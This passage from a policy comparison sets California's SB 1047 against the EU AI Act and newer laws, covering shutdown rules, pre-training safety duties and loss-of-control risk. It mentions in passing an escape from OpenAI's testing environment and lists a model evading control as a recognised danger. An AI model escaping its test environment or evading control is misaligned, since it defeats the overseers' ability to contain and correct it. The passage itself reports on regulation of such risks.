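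SB 1047 went beyond the EU rules in other respects. CSIS says the bill's shutdown rule extended well past anything negotiators considered for the AI Act. The bill's safety duties also began before training, so California could have challenged OpenAI's testing environment without first proving that the escape affected a market.

The enacted laws are slightly closer than SB 1047 to the EU rules in the harms they cover. They list a model evading control as a separate danger, which SB 1047 did not, and the Code requires every signatory to assess loss of control among other risks.
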